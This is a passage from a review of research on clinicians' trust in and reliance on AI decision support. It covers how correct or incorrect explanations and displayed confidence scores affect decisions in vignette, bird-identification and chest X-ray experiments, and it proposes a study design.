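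In the ratings for single images, participants who had correctly rejected the AI's suggestion rated less correct heat maps as more useful, which suggests that a bad map had helped them spot the error. Ratings of text explanations showed no such pattern.

Survey results also differ on how much explanations matter to clinicians, partly because the questions cover different things. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez surveyed 41 health professionals in *Towards HCXAI* and found that clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, though the professionals still asked for explanations. Similarly, the clinicians interviewed in Australia wanted reasons but cared more about whether the alerts were accurate.

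In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, 68 clinicians rated AI tools described in short written scenarios. They rated explainability higher than trustworthiness. Average explainability ratings ranged from 3.92 for a triage scenario to 4.54 for another, but trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly between scenarios. So clinicians can find one tool easier to understand than another without clearly trusting it more. But with only 68 people divided among three scenarios, the study could have missed small or moderate differences.

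Vignette ratings can show what clinicians notice and say they want. They are a poor guide to what clinicians do on a ward, because a nurse can rate an alert with conflicting reasons 3 out of 5 for trust without having to decide whether to act on it.

Some studies now record decisions as well. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted or rejected each of 21 AI recommendations and rated their trust in it. The researchers had decided in advance which recommendations were correct, so they could compare acceptance with correctness. This tests reliance much better than a rating alone, although the patients were fictional and wrong decisions had no real consequences.

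### Adding a confidence signal

Most research on flawed AI has looked at incorrect advice and neglected incorrect explanations, according to Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues in *Imperfections of XAI*. One exception is an experiment in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made people less accurate, particularly those who knew less about birds, according to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026).

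The bird experiment also varied how certain the explanations sounded. The researchers tried to recruit people who knew about birds. The 136 participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation that used assertive words such as "definitely", tentative ones such as "might be", or neither. The AI was right about six of the 12 birds, and its explanations were correct for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

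In the closest thing to a direct comparison of apparent confidence and explanation quality, people with less knowledge of birds were more likely to correct a wrong answer after correct advice if the explanation was also correct. The certainty of the wording made no significant difference to whether people accepted correct advice or resisted wrong advice, and it did not significantly change the effect of a correct explanation.

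That result doesn't show that clinicians would ignore a high probability shown with a bad explanation. The participants were not clinicians, and a word such as "definitely" is a weaker signal than a calibrated probability of 0.95. Each participant also saw each combination of wording, explanation and advice only once, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Incorrect explanations may also cause lasting harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes a later experiment in which people classified architectural styles with text explanations from an AI. Incorrect explanations impaired their performance both with the AI and when they did the task alone afterwards. If the same happened on a ward, a trainee who was right to follow each alert could still learn the wrong warning signs from repeatedly reading incorrect explanations.

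One experiment varied both a numerical confidence score and the explanation shown to 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the others in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. The display showed a random confidence score between 65% and 94%. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area of the X-ray, and others saw a typical image of the suggested disease for comparison.

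| | Box on the X-ray | Typical image for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant in the first row but not in the second. Physicians also agreed faster with advice that came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Displayed confidence mattered only in combination with the physician's expertise. When the advice was right, physicians who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with typical images only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. Perhaps a specific location and a high confidence score together persuaded the less expert physicians, while radiologists needed something they could check when the AI's confidence was low. The result is a three-way interaction with an adjusted p-value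 of 0.04, so another study should confirm it before anyone designs separate displays for the two groups.

Displayed confidence had no significant effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their own diagnosis.

The experiment does not show how physicians respond when confidence and explanation disagree, because the two always matched. To imitate a realistic tool, the researchers drew more precise boxes when confidence was high and looser ones when it was low, so no physician saw 94% beside a vague box. The comparison image was likewise a textbook example at high confidence and a subtler one at low confidence. An apparent effect of the confidence number could therefore have come from the precision of the box, or the other way round.

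### The experiment that is missing

Researchers would have to vary confidence and explanation consistency separately to find out how clinicians react when a high-confidence prediction has an inconsistent explanation. Each clinician would first answer alone, then see predictions with high and low confidence, each with a consistent or inconsistent explanation. Some predictions in every group would have to be wrong. The researchers could then compare how often clinicians switched to correct and incorrect advice in each group, and check whether an inconsistency warning made them reject more wrong predictions than correct ones.

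High-confidence errors with inconsistent explanations are the most important cases to study, and also the hardest. If a tool is calibrated at 0.95, a clinician who judges 20 such predictions will see about one error. A hundred clinicians would see about 100 errors, and if 45% of those had inconsistent explanations, researchers would have only about 45 decisions to test whether the warning helped. They could include more errors, but then the displayed 0.95 would be false, and clinicians who followed it would look over-reliant even though they had used the number as intended.

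One solution is to keep the confidence calibrated and show each clinician many more cases. Another is to use a lower confidence, such as 0.80, where one prediction in five is wrong. The second needs fewer cases, but it would not show whether clinicians still pay attention to an inconsistent explanation when the confidence is close to 1.

The form of the warning would probably matter as well. A clinician shown two conflicting lists of factors has to work out what the conflict means, and she may resolve it by choosing the list she prefers. A message such as "reasons unstable" is quicker to read, but she might take it to mean that the prediction is probably wrong, when at a confidence of 0.95 it would usually still be right. If the inconsistency predicts errors at all, adjusting the displayed probability to account for it would avoid both problems.

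Researchers should also test how clinicians react to a reassuring consistency score. In the invented example of 1,000 predictions, a "reasons stable" label would appear beside more than half of the tool's mistakes. Kayser and colleagues found that text with a lot of correct information made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and the label could have the same effect.
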